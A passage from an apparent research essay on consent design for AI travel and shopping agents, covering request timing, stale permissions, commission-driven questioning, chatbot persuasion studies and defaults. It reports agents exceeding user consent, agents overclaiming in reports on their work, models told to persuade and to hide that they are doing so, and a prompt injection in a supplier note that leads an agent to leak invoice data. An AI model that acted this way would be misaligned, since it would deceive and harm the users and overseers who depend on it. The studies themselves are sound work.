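Their paper makes an argument about the design without testing it in an experiment, and the eight seconds may matter less than the title suggests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, also about eight seconds each, with no countdown. But they could reread the request on a screen, while an Alexa user has to remember it.

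The point about effort is harder to dismiss. Suppose a traveller would dislike sharing a phone number about as much as losing €5, and starting again with another service about as much as losing €8. If the agent asks at the beginning, the traveller refuses and goes elsewhere with almost no effort, but if it asks at the end, the traveller agrees, because €5 is less than €8. The agent gets consent by waiting until refusing would mean starting again, and this works even if the traveller makes no mistake and isn't biased towards the present.

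Users also have their own time pressures. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* reported not reading anything when work was due in three hours.

Studies of phone permissions offer better experimental evidence on timing. In *Understanding User Consent Choices* (Elbitar, 2025), 473 people tried clickable copies of real apps from a set of 30. Each person saw four permission requests, each in a different app. Requests appeared either when the app opened or when the person used the feature that needed the permission, with or without a sentence explaining their purpose.

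People granted 74% of requests that came at the start without an explanation. Asking at the moment of use instead multiplied the odds of a "yes" by 1.48, and giving an explanation multiplied them by 2.73. Odds are the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no", so the percentage of requests granted grows by a smaller factor than the odds do. Based on these odds, it would rise from 74% to about 81% with better timing alone, 89% with an explanation alone and 92% with both.

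When the app gave no explanation, people who got the request at the moment of use also felt better informed and found its purpose clearer. When the app did explain the request, timing made no significant difference to either. A higher acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove that the timing steered people, since they may say yes more often because they can see what the permission is for.

Seymour and colleagues cite an earlier publication of this experiment as a reason to return to asking in advance. The results on understanding count against that, unless the early request comes with a good explanation. But the participants had no real data at stake and had put in only a few taps, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a request that arrives after twenty minutes of planning a trip.

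### Consent that becomes out of date

A traveller lets an agent book any hotel under €150 a night for the Lisbon conference, and clicks "don't ask again". In August, the same agent plans a family holiday and uses that permission to book a non-refundable room for four people without asking. The traveller had only consented to a booking for the conference.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies how people's dealings with agents go wrong, describes the problem of a permission that remains available after its original conditions have changed. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined how eight commercial agents handle permissions and reproduced the problem on three systems, where legitimately obtained permissions could still be misused after the context changed. Tying each permission more closely to a specific action reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because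 time still passed between the consent and the action.

Approval fatigue makes this problem worse, because people who tire of prompts grant broad, lasting permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the user was approving. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands.

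Automated checks can also apply a user's earlier consent to actions it didn't cover. Anthropic tested an early version of its check on 52 real actions where Claude went beyond what the user wanted, and the check let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had already agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

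To avoid this, an agent would need to know which changes call for a new question. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording an agent's agreement to the rules of the services it uses, lists three: the service publishes a new policy, the agent's capabilities change, or the agent starts to act for a different person. In the holiday example, only the traveller's needs changed, which is much harder for software to detect.

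An expiry date is a cruder solution. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that something makes the traveller object to the old permission. The chance of an objection is then almost 10% after two months and 46% after a year. With L at €40, c at €2 and q at 80%, asking becomes worthwhile once p, the chance of an objection, passes 6.25%, so the agent should ask again after two months. For a permission that could cost the traveller €4,000, it should ask again much sooner.

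### Early consent or consent at the moment of action

An agent can ask for everything it needs in one batch at the start, or ask about each action as it comes up. At the start, the traveller has invested little and can easily walk away. Asking then also interrupts the traveller only once and avoids a decision about an upgrade at the gate.

A single early request can also show how the steps fit together. An agent might ask for permission to read the traveller's calendar and later for permission to email the hotel. Each permission seems harmless, but together they let the agent tell the hotel about a medical appointment. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) warns that individually approved operations can combine to exceed the original consent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested approval screens that show the combined effect of an agent's actions.

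But early consent requires people to decide before they know the details. At the start, the traveller doesn't know which hotel will have a room, what it will cost or whether the flight will be late. A batch can also hide one bad item among nine good ones, and everything in it starts to go out of date at once.

People also seem reluctant to decide in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 23 of the 35 people who wrote rules chose "ask" for private data, and only ten chose "never". Every action involving private data in the study went beyond the assigned task, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful. Choosing "ask" was reasonable because people couldn't have known what requests would come, but it meant they had to decide on each request as it arrived.

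Checks at a few points during the task are a possible compromise. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 40%, and an early error may force the user to redo everything. A check after the fifth step catches earlier errors while there is less to redo. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places such checks to minimise the expected total time, including the time needed to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. In an experiment with 48 participants, 81% preferred these checks to a single check at the end, and participants finished their tasks 13.54% faster with them.

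Participants in that experiment had to watch the agent and repair its mistakes, so they had more reason to pay attention than someone who hands over a task and does something else. The model also minimises time, and the most time-efficient moment to check for errors isn't necessarily a fair moment to offer an upgrade.

When an agent should ask depends largely on what the user would learn by waiting. If the agent knows the price and terms of the insurance at the start, waiting until checkout gives the traveller no new information and adds only effort and pressure. If a cancelled flight forces a change of plan, the agent has to ask then because it couldn't have described the options earlier. The traveller can still set limits in advance, such as a maximum price and a ban on sharing passport data without asking. If the traveller declined the insurance at the start and nothing about the trip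 or the policy has changed, asking again at checkout can only help the seller.

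## Choosing what to ask and how to describe it

Even a well-timed question can steer the answer. Preference elicitation means asking users questions to learn what they want. An agent can usually ask only a few before the user loses patience, and it has to guess the user's other preferences. If it chooses its questions with a commission in mind, it can lead a user who answers honestly to the wrong product without saying anything false.

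### A truthful answer to the wrong question

In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones, each scored from 0 to 10 on three features. Li doesn't name the first feature, but it could be sound quality.

| | Sound quality | Comfort | Battery life | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 103 |
| Headphones B | 4 | 10 | 6 | 114 |

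One shopper cares mostly about sound, and gives it 68% of the weight, comfort 22% and battery life 10%. Another cares mostly about comfort, and gives it 68%, sound 22% and battery life 10%. A pair's value to a shopper is the weighted average of its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The dearer pair also loses a little for its price (the difference divided by 400). For the shopper who cares about sound,

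value of A = 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.760

value of B = 0.68 × 0.4 + 0.22 × 1.0 + 0.10 × 0.6 − 11/400 = 0.525

For the shopper who cares about comfort, A is worth 0.530 and B is worth 0.801.

The agent asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Both shoppers truthfully answer "wearing comfort". The recommender now has the same information about each of them, so it recommends B to both. The shopper who cares about sound loses 0.235, almost a third of what A would have been worth.

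The recommender's reasoning is correct, given the information it has. If it starts by treating all sets of priorities as equally likely, each feature has an expected weight of one third. The answer raises the expected weight of comfort to a half, lowers that of battery life to a sixth, and leaves sound quality at a third. With those weights, B is worth 0.706 and A 0.600. The problem is the question, which compares B's best feature with one on which the headphones tie and leaves out A's best feature. If the recommender had asked about sound and comfort, the shoppers would have given different answers and each would have got the pair that suited them better.

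The trick works only if the agent can predict the answers. If shoppers' priorities were spread evenly over the three features, half would say "battery life", the recommender would offer them A, and B's maker would sell no more than it would with a fair question. An agent that has read a user's mailbox is in a good position to predict that user's answers.

An outsider couldn't tell from the conversation which shopper had lost out, because the products, question, answer and recommendation are the same for both. Li could tell only because the example specifies the shoppers' priorities in advance.

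### Li's test with simulated shoppers

Li then tested whether a language model would write such questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol wrote one question for each of 40 cases involving chairs, vacuum cleaners, laptops and tents, under three instructions. The neutral instruction was to ask about a useful trade-off. The mild commercial instruction added that the platform benefits from one product, but that the model should stay helpful. The targeted instruction was to ask about the sponsored product's best feature and omit the rival's. A separate recommender saw the products, the question and the answer, but not which product was sponsored.

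No people took part as shoppers. A program compared two hidden weights and always answered truthfully.

With neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. The mild commercial instruction changed none of its choices, and the model still asked about both features that differed between the products in 39 of the 40 cases. The targeted instruction raised the sponsored share to 70%, leaving the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. In eight of the other 28 cases, both products were over the shopper's budget, so no question could have led to a sale.

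A second language model made the same choice as the first for all 120 questions and answers, and a simple statistical recommender showed a similar effect. A better recommender would therefore probably not solve the problem.

Li also had a language model judge 20 of the targeted conversations. It rated every recommendation as consistent with the shopper's answer, although five of those shoppers had lost more than 0.05. But it also judged that none of the 20 questions had covered the real trade-off, so a reviewer who read only the recommendations would miss the problem. When Li added a neutral follow-up question wherever the first answer left too much doubt, which was 60% of the targeted cases, the average loss fell to almost nothing. Asking the neutral question first would have worked just as well and saved the shopper a question.

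Li's test shows that the choice of question can redirect sales, but not that any shop uses questions this way. Li invented the shoppers' priorities, built every product category on the same template, and got a harmful result only by instructing the model to produce one. The mild instruction did no harm, but only one model wrote the questions, so that result may not hold for other models. Models that make the recommendation themselves can be easier to sway. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), most of the 23 models in an earlier study recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when softly nudged.

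Unlike Li's shoppers, real shoppers also don't always know what they want. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help users construct preferences as well as elicit them. If someone has never thought about headphones, a question about comfort may make comfort seem like the thing to care about. Li's shoppers have fixed priorities, so an agent's questions can leave those priorities undiscovered but can't change them. The effect on real people could be larger because questions can change their priorities, or smaller because they can tell the agent that they care more about something else, such as sound.

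### Selling the question

An agent's provider could directly sell advertisers the choice of which question the agent asks. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang, 2025) works out how such an auction might run. In its example, a user asks about running shoes. The user is equally likely to run on trails or roads, and equally likely to be a beginner or experienced. One advertiser sells professional trail shoes and values a sale at $50. Another sells road shoes for beginners and values a sale at $30.

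If the assistant asks nothing, it shows the trail advertiser's ad, which has a 30% chance of a sale and is worth $15. If it first finds out whether the user runs on trails, it can match the ad to the answer. Half the time it shows an ad for trail shoes, worth $30, and half the time one for road shoes, worth $18, for an average of $24. Each of these ads has a 60% chance of a sale. Finding out only whether the user is an experienced trail runner gives an average of $20.25, so the auction picks the question about trails.

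That is also a sensible question from the runner's point of view. But the auction maximises only the advertisers' gains, and the runner's interests count only if they make a sale more likely. Asking "Are your old shoes worn out?" could save the runner the price of a pair, but it would add nothing to the advertisers' total gains, because the answer affects both advertisers equally and doesn't change which ad is best.

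Bhawalkar and Wang work at Google Research and state that their paper makes no claims about employers' plans. Some companies have already sold something similar. Amazon Ads' *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026) announced that prompts that can open a conversation with Amazon's shopping assistant would become generally available to US advertisers on March 25, with a charge for each click. Amazon Ads reports in *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) that almost one in five shoppers who use one of these prompts go on chatting with the assistant about the advertised brand. Qiu and Mei's *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that Perplexity tried sponsored follow-up questions but has reportedly phased them out.

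Amazon's prompts invite the shopper to find out more about a product, while the agent in Li's test questions the shopper and uses the answer to choose a product. A shopper can recognise Amazon's prompt as promotion because it is about a brand, whereas an agent's question such as "comfort or battery life?" mentions no brand.

### How the agent describes the options

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how much an agent's description of a product affects what people choose, in two experiments with 2,012 American eBook readers. Each participant chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average as good as the rest.

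Some participants used a search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. For one chatbot group, sponsored books came first but had neutral descriptions. For another, the researchers told the model to persuade participants to choose the sponsored books. A third group faced the same persuasion, but with a warning and "Sponsored" labels. For the last group, the researchers told the model to persuade participants and hide that it was doing so.

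| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

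A reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first barely raised that rate in search or in chat. The conversational format therefore had little effect by itself, and the large increase came from what the model wrote.

The models rarely lied outright about the books. They praised sponsored books lavishly, linked them to the reader's tastes and wrote 67 more words about each one than about its rivals. They often added claims about a book's reception that couldn't be confirmed from the catalogue. But the best predictors of a reader choosing a sponsored book were attaching caveats to the other books and describing them too flatly to interest the reader. Salvi and colleagues didn't vary the tactics experimentally, so a model may have used more of them in conversations where the reader was already easier to persuade.

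A travel agent could do the same in a consent request. It might write, "The Alfama hotel is a lovely spot that fits your love of old towns. There's also a business hotel near the station, though some guests mention noise." All of this may be true, but with this wording the traveller will almost certainly approve the Alfama hotel.

Instructions to hide the persuasion made it weaker but much harder to notice. In the concealed group, 14.6% of participants reported some bias, compared with about 11% when the descriptions were neutral. In the search group, participants who reported bias were mostly guessing, since only about 24% of the books they named were sponsored.

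### Why labels did so little

Readers chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often with the labels and warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with a drop of 15 points or a small rise. The group with labels also took part a few weeks after the group without them, which makes the comparison slightly weaker than one within a single experiment. Even so, more than half of the readers who knew the chatbot would promote some books chose a promoted one.

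Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that a chatbot changed people's opinions less when they saw its instructions than when they saw only a label identifying it as AI. In their experiment, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a political policy. It moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when there was no disclosure, and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as AI, which almost everyone already knew. It moved opinions by only 6.3 points in a third group, who saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal.

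The two results may differ because a "Sponsored" label identifies the product but doesn't explain what the chatbot is doing to sell it. A reader can see the label and still take "this one is perfect for you" as honest advice. However, readers in the book experiment were also warned that the chatbot would promote some products, so they knew something about its intentions. The details of the method, or the discovery that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal, may be what helped in the political experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed participants all the information together, so they can't separate the effects of each part. People may also resist political persuasion more than a book recommendation.

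The book experiment measures what a model can do when its operator tells it to sell, but neither experiment shows how providers behave today. Qiu and Mei reviewed the companies' public documents in May 2026 and found that those with advertising in their major assistants described it as labelled and separate from the assistant's answer. Anthropic says Claude will have no advertising.

### Were the readers worse off?

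After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again.

| Group | Kept the book before the debriefing | Kept it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat with persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasion with labels and a warning | 38.8% | 33.8% |
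| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The differences between the groups before the debriefing were not statistically significant. If persuasion had led people to choose books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the dollar. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models genuinely convinced people.

But readers can keep a book and still be worse off for having been steered to it. Suppose a reader would have valued an unsponsored book at $4 and values the sponsored one at $2. The reader would keep either rather than take $1, so the test would not detect the $2 loss. To measure it, the researchers would have had to compare the sponsored book with the one the reader would otherwise have chosen.

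The valuation also came right after the sales talk. A chatbot that calls a book unforgettable can make a reader willing to give up more for it without making it any better to read. Readers in all the groups were similarly confident that their book would suit them, but they hadn't read it yet.

The experiment also put participants at little risk of harm. The catalogue came from lists of the decade's best books, so even a random choice was likely to be decent, and participants didn't pay for it. An agent that steers a traveller towards a worse insurance policy could do more damage.

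In the group that faced undisguised persuasion without labels, 152 readers first kept their book. After the debriefing, 26 of them switched to the dollar, while five other readers switched to the book. Some may have been annoyed at the manipulation, and others may have valued the book less because the praise came from a biased source. The readers who had seen labels and a warning changed their minds at about the same rate, which suggests that they learned something from the debriefing that they hadn't learned from the labels. Most readers who had kept the book still kept it, but the figures can't settle the ethical question of whether such an endorsement excuses the influence.

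The harm doesn't fall only on readers, either. When a model undersells the other books, their authors lose sales for reasons unrelated to quality.

### Accurate requests that leave out the important part

A consent request can also mislead without persuasive language. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

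Everything in that request is true. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may send files, and the file has an ordinary name. But the request omits where the file's contents came from, and knowing that would make the user refuse.

The researchers tested whether a fuller request would help. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests would have broken the user's original instruction. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

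- The conventional prompt briefly described the next action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact file, recipient and other settings.
- The log added the user's original instruction and a list of everything the agent had done, in order of time.
- The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log, but put the instruction at the top and combined the relevant steps into a statement of what the action would do. For the invoices, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

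| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from supplying the missing facts: unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points between the conventional prompt and the log. A screen that arranged the same facts around their consequence was associated with a further drop of 8.3 points, or 7.9 after statistical adjustment. The plausible range for the adjusted figure runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so this screen may be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals, though people decided faster with it.

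When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. One sentence may not be enough to explain how data passed through several files.

### What a fuller request costs

The extra information also made people refuse more legitimate requests. In the experiment half of all requests were unsafe, but in ordinary use very few would be. Suppose ten requests in 1,000 are unsafe and people behave as they did in the experiment. With the conventional prompt, they approve about 5.5 of the unsafe requests and wrongly refuse about 83 legitimate ones. With the consequence screen, they approve about 2.4 unsafe requests and wrongly refuse about 140 legitimate ones. The consequence screen stops about three more unsafe actions but causes about 58 more needless refusals, and it takes about twice as long to read.

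This affects the earlier rule that asking is worthwhile when p × q × L > c. People refused 45% of unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and about 76% with the consequence screen. If we use those figures for q, and the extra reading time raises c from €2 to about €4, then at p = 10% the longer request is better only when the possible loss exceeds about €67. The agent should save it for actions such as sending confidential files or paying for a non-refundable trip, and use something shorter for a €29 policy. Counting the needless refusals would raise the threshold further.

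### Who supplies the facts

A consequence screen helps only if its facts are right. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the facts come from separate software that records what the agent does and never relies on the agent's own account.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined how agents report on their reviews of a set of files. When an agent had not opened every file, its report was misleading 80.4% of the time, because it either claimed more than the agent had done or failed to disclose the gap. The rate exceeded 50% for every model. These were reports on finished work, not consent requests, but an agent that fails to mention unread files when it isn't trying to persuade anyone can't be relied on to mention an inconvenient fact when it asks for approval.

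Separate software also makes mistakes. The recording system caught 107 of 120 violations in its own test. When part of the agent's activity went unrecorded, it caught only 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. A person who trusts a clear but incomplete summary may check less carefully than one who has to read the log.

The invoice request leaves out something the agent has done, while a request shaped by a commission is more likely to leave out something the agent could have done instead. "Shall I book the hotel by the river for €118 a night?" can be accurate even if the agent has found a similar room for €95 that pays no commission. A record of the agent's actions would reveal this only if it included the rejected hotels. If the agent searched a single booking site, the cheaper room might not appear in the record. Qiu and Mei point out that nobody can attach a "Sponsored"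 label to an omission. To detect one, a reviewer would need to know what the agent would have offered without the commission.

A consent request can't list every hotel the agent rejected, so the agent has to choose what to include. The software workers in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. The consequence screen helps with the first and third, but its design principles don't mention whether an action can be undone, which may matter most for a hotel booking.

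The agent could still keep the request short: "The hotel by the river costs €118 a night and is non-refundable. A similar room nearby costs €95. We earn a commission on the one by the river." Each of these facts could change the traveller's answer, and a provider that wants the commission has a reason to mention only the €118 price.

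## Choosing what happens if the user says nothing

Some users won't answer a consent request, however well the agent words it, and the agent still has to do something, even if it only waits. Similarly, a user who never opens the settings page gets the level of supervision the provider chose.

### Why people stay with the default

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from retirement savings. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied an American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k), a pension plan that workers pay into from their wages. New employees previously had to sign up, but now they were enrolled unless they opted out. About 50% of employees took part under the old rule and 86% under the new one, according to *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021).

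The company also had to choose a contribution rate and a fund for employees who said nothing. It chose 3% of pay and a cautious money-market fund. Many of the new employees kept both, although few of the earlier ones had picked that combination. Madrian and Shea compared people hired at different times rather than assigning them to groups at random, but a change in the workforce would hardly explain why so many people ended up with the company's exact choices.

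People keep defaults partly because accepting one takes less effort than comparing the alternatives. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) had people either pay 25 cents to choose among small investments themselves or let a stranger called Pat choose for free. People left the decision to Pat 55% of the time when keeping control meant making a new choice, but 31% of the time when it only meant reusing a choice they had already made. They never learned what Pat had chosen, so better information about Pat can't explain the difference. An agent could probably get more users to say "you decide" by making them start from scratch on every trip instead of offering them their last choice again.

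Procrastination has a similar effect. Because of present bias, changing a default seems like less effort if it can wait until tomorrow, and it seems that way again the next day.

A default can also look like a recommendation. Madrian and Shea concluded that some employees took their company's default as investment advice. An agent's default may influence users even more, because they have asked the agent for help.

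Finally, people become attached to the default and judge the alternatives by what they would have to give up. A traveller may see removing insurance already included in a booking as losing protection, but see adding the same insurance as spending €29.

### How large the effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-out default, where people get something unless they refuse it, with an opt-in default, where they get it only if they ask. The average effect (d) was 0.68 standard deviations. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, the opt-out default raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points.

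The 58 effects varied widely. Forty-six were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were negative. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases than on other decisions. They also worked better when the design suggested a recommendation or presented the default as the status quo. How easy it was to leave the default made no significant difference, but few of the studies made it much harder. Jachimowicz and colleagues contrast these studies with Chile, where people could once refuse to be organ donors by ticking a box but later needed a notarised statement.

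An average gap of 27 points doesn't show how far either default moves people from what they would choose for themselves. White describes an organ-donation experiment that included a third group with no default. In that group, 79% chose to donate, compared with 82% when donating was the default and 42% when not donating was the default. Compared with having no default, the donation default raised the rate by 3 points and the opposite default lowered it by 37. Jachimowicz and colleagues left out comparisons with a forced choice, so their average can't separate the two effects.

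Researchers also disagree about how much to trust such averages, because journals tend to publish studies that find an effect. The dispute began with a 2022 review that reported an average d of 0.43 across 447 effects from all kinds of nudges. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for missing studies and got 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, its estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and it called the evidence for them undecided. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) was similarly sceptical about nudges in general but named defaults as an exception.

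Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero averages depend on the correction methods' assumption that the true effects of different nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the published effects are positive, a curve centred near zero implies that researchers left many negative effects unpublished. But the published data would look the same if most nudges had tiny positive effects and a few had large ones. Under the sceptics' own models, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

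That last figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because any spread of effects centred on zero has a positive half, whose average is always positive. The figure would help designers only if they knew in advance which nudges belonged in that half. Replication Index's argument that one average for all nudges means little is stronger. The 447 effects include one from a study in which cafeteria customers ate more because they got larger portions.

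Other figures need similar care. New Economics Papers (2025), a bulletin of research abstracts, lists a working paper that pooled earlier reviews of behavioural interventions and found a corrected average effect of only 0.063. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022) discusses a comparison in which nudges had an average effect of 8.7 percentage points in academic papers but only 1.4 in government trials. That comparison excluded changes to defaults, so it isn't evidence that defaults are weak.

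For defaults alone, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives an average of 0.58, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 1.00. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for missing studies and found that, if anything, large effects were underreported, but they warn that their tests are unreliable when results vary this much. Defaults probably change many choices, but nobody can predict from these averages how a particular default in an AI travel agent would affect what users choose.

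### How a fallback can steer an attentive user

All four reasons for keeping a default involve something that stops a user from simply picking the best option. A default can steer someone even when none of those reasons applies. In 1978 the political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model in which an official proposes a public budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fixed fallback budget applies. When the fallback is very low, an official who wants to spend more can get a larger budget approved, because voters accept anything they prefer to the fallback.

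Suppose the traveller's ideal Lisbon hotel costs €150 a night. Cheaper hotels are too basic, more expensive ones aren't worth the money, and the traveller dislikes a hotel €10 below the ideal price as much as one €10 above it. The agent proposes one hotel and books the fallback if the traveller refuses or doesn't answer.

| Price of the fallback | Distance from the ideal | Highest offer the traveller accepts |
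|---|---|---|
| €150 | €0 | €150 |
| €100 | €50 | €200 |
| €60 | €90 | €240 |

With a fallback of €60, the traveller would be €90 away from the ideal by refusing, and is no further away at €240. For any fallback at or below the ideal, the highest acceptable offer is

2 × ideal − fallback

If the provider earns a 10% commission, lowering the fallback from €150 to €60 raises its income from €15 to €24 a night. The traveller reads everything, makes no mistake and still pays €90 more than the ideal price. Nobody stays at the €60 hotel, so an auditor who counted the people who ended up with the default would find none and might conclude that the default had no influence.

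The result assumes that the agent knows the traveller's ideal price, tries to sell the most expensive room it can, and makes only one offer. It also assumes that the traveller believes the fallback will happen and accepts an offer that is just as good as the fallback. If the agent is unsure of the ideal price, it has to offer something cheaper or risk a refusal. If each euro above the ideal bothers the traveller twice as much as a euro below it, the highest acceptable offer with a €60 fallback drops from €240 to €195.

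Being able to look elsewhere changes the result most. Suppose the traveller could find a hotel at the ideal price of €150 on another site, but would dislike the search as much as being €20 away from that price. The traveller would then refuse anything above €170, even with a fallback of €60. If the other site's best room cost €165, the limit would be €185, because looking elsewhere would involve both the search and a price €15 above the ideal.

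A user can usually also type "find me something around €150", which a voter facing a fixed ballot can't do, so the model gives an upper limit on this kind of steering. The agent's influence gets closer to that limit if the offer expires in ten minutes, or if the user chose an agent to avoid searching.

### What an agent can do with silence

When the Lisbon traveller doesn't answer, the agent can do nothing until they reply. This avoids unwanted purchases, but if there is a 30% chance that the fare will rise by €60 overnight, waiting costs an average of €18. Doing nothing makes sense when an action is expensive to reverse and can wait, such as buying a non-refundable ticket for a trip six months away.

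The agent can instead announce what it plans to do and go ahead after a delay. Whether this is reasonable depends on how likely a silent user is to object. Suppose 20% of travellers would object to a plan. Among those who read the message, 90% of objectors reply in time, but only 30% of the others do. If everyone reads the message, about 3% of the silent travellers object. If half of them never see it, the figure is about 14%. An agent should therefore find out whether the user has seen the message before it treats silence as agreement. Going ahead is easiest to defend when waiting would hurt the user and the user can undo the result, as with a room that has free cancellation.

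Documented examples of agents that proceed when the user says nothing are hard to find. The closest case is OpenAI's 2025 agent, which could sometimes continue without the feedback it had requested, though not at checkout. Amazon's Alexa asked again instead of assuming a "yes".

Preselecting an option is milder if the user still has to press a button. The traveller might see three hotels with one already ticked. If they don't respond, the agent books nothing, but they may take the tick as advice. The tick helps them if the agent has a good reason to recommend that hotel, but misleads them if the agent chose it for a commission.

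The agent can also personalise the default, for example by including insurance only for people who usually buy it. Or it can require an active choice, which means it won't continue until the user picks something. But a passenger without internet access can't answer, so the agent still needs a default, which could be not to book.

### When each option serves the user

Consider 100 travellers, of whom 60 want insurance and 40 don't. As before, the policy is worth €10 to a traveller who wants it and costs one who doesn't €40, and deciding takes €2 worth of attention. Suppose only half of the people who get the wrong default correct it. The provider earns €25 for each policy.

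| What the agent does | Travellers left with the wrong outcome | Total cost to travellers | Provider's commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves insurance out unless the traveller asks | 30 | €360 | €750 |
| Adds insurance unless the traveller refuses | 20 | €840 | €2,000 |
| Guesses for each traveller and is right 90% of the time | 5 | €120 | €1,475 |
| Requires every traveller to choose | 0 | €200 | €1,500 |

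Most travellers want the insurance, and adding it automatically leaves fewer people with the wrong outcome than leaving it out. But adding it automatically also does travellers the most harm overall, because an unwanted policy does four times as much harm as a missing one. It also earns the provider the most. A provider could truthfully defend this default by saying that most travellers want the insurance.

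Personalised defaults do best here if the agent guesses right more than about 83% of the time. Below that, an active choice is better. At 70%, personalised defaults cost travellers €360, the same as leaving insurance out for everyone. A provider could also make the agent lean towards "yes" whenever it was unsure, and each wrong guess would look like an honest mistake.

If 97 of the 100 travellers wanted insurance, adding it automatically would cost them about €63 in total, compared with €200 for making everyone choose. A common default therefore works better than an active choice when people want nearly the same thing, but not when their preferences differ.

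Gabriel Carroll and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009). At the company they studied, requiring new employees to say whether they wanted to join the retirement plan raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points compared with an opt-in system. In their mathematical model, an active choice is best when people tend to procrastinate and have very different needs. Limited financial knowledge favours automatic enrolment, because people who have to choose may choose badly. In the insurance example, if one in five forced answers were wrong, an active choice would cost travellers €640 instead of €200, and leaving insurance out would be better.

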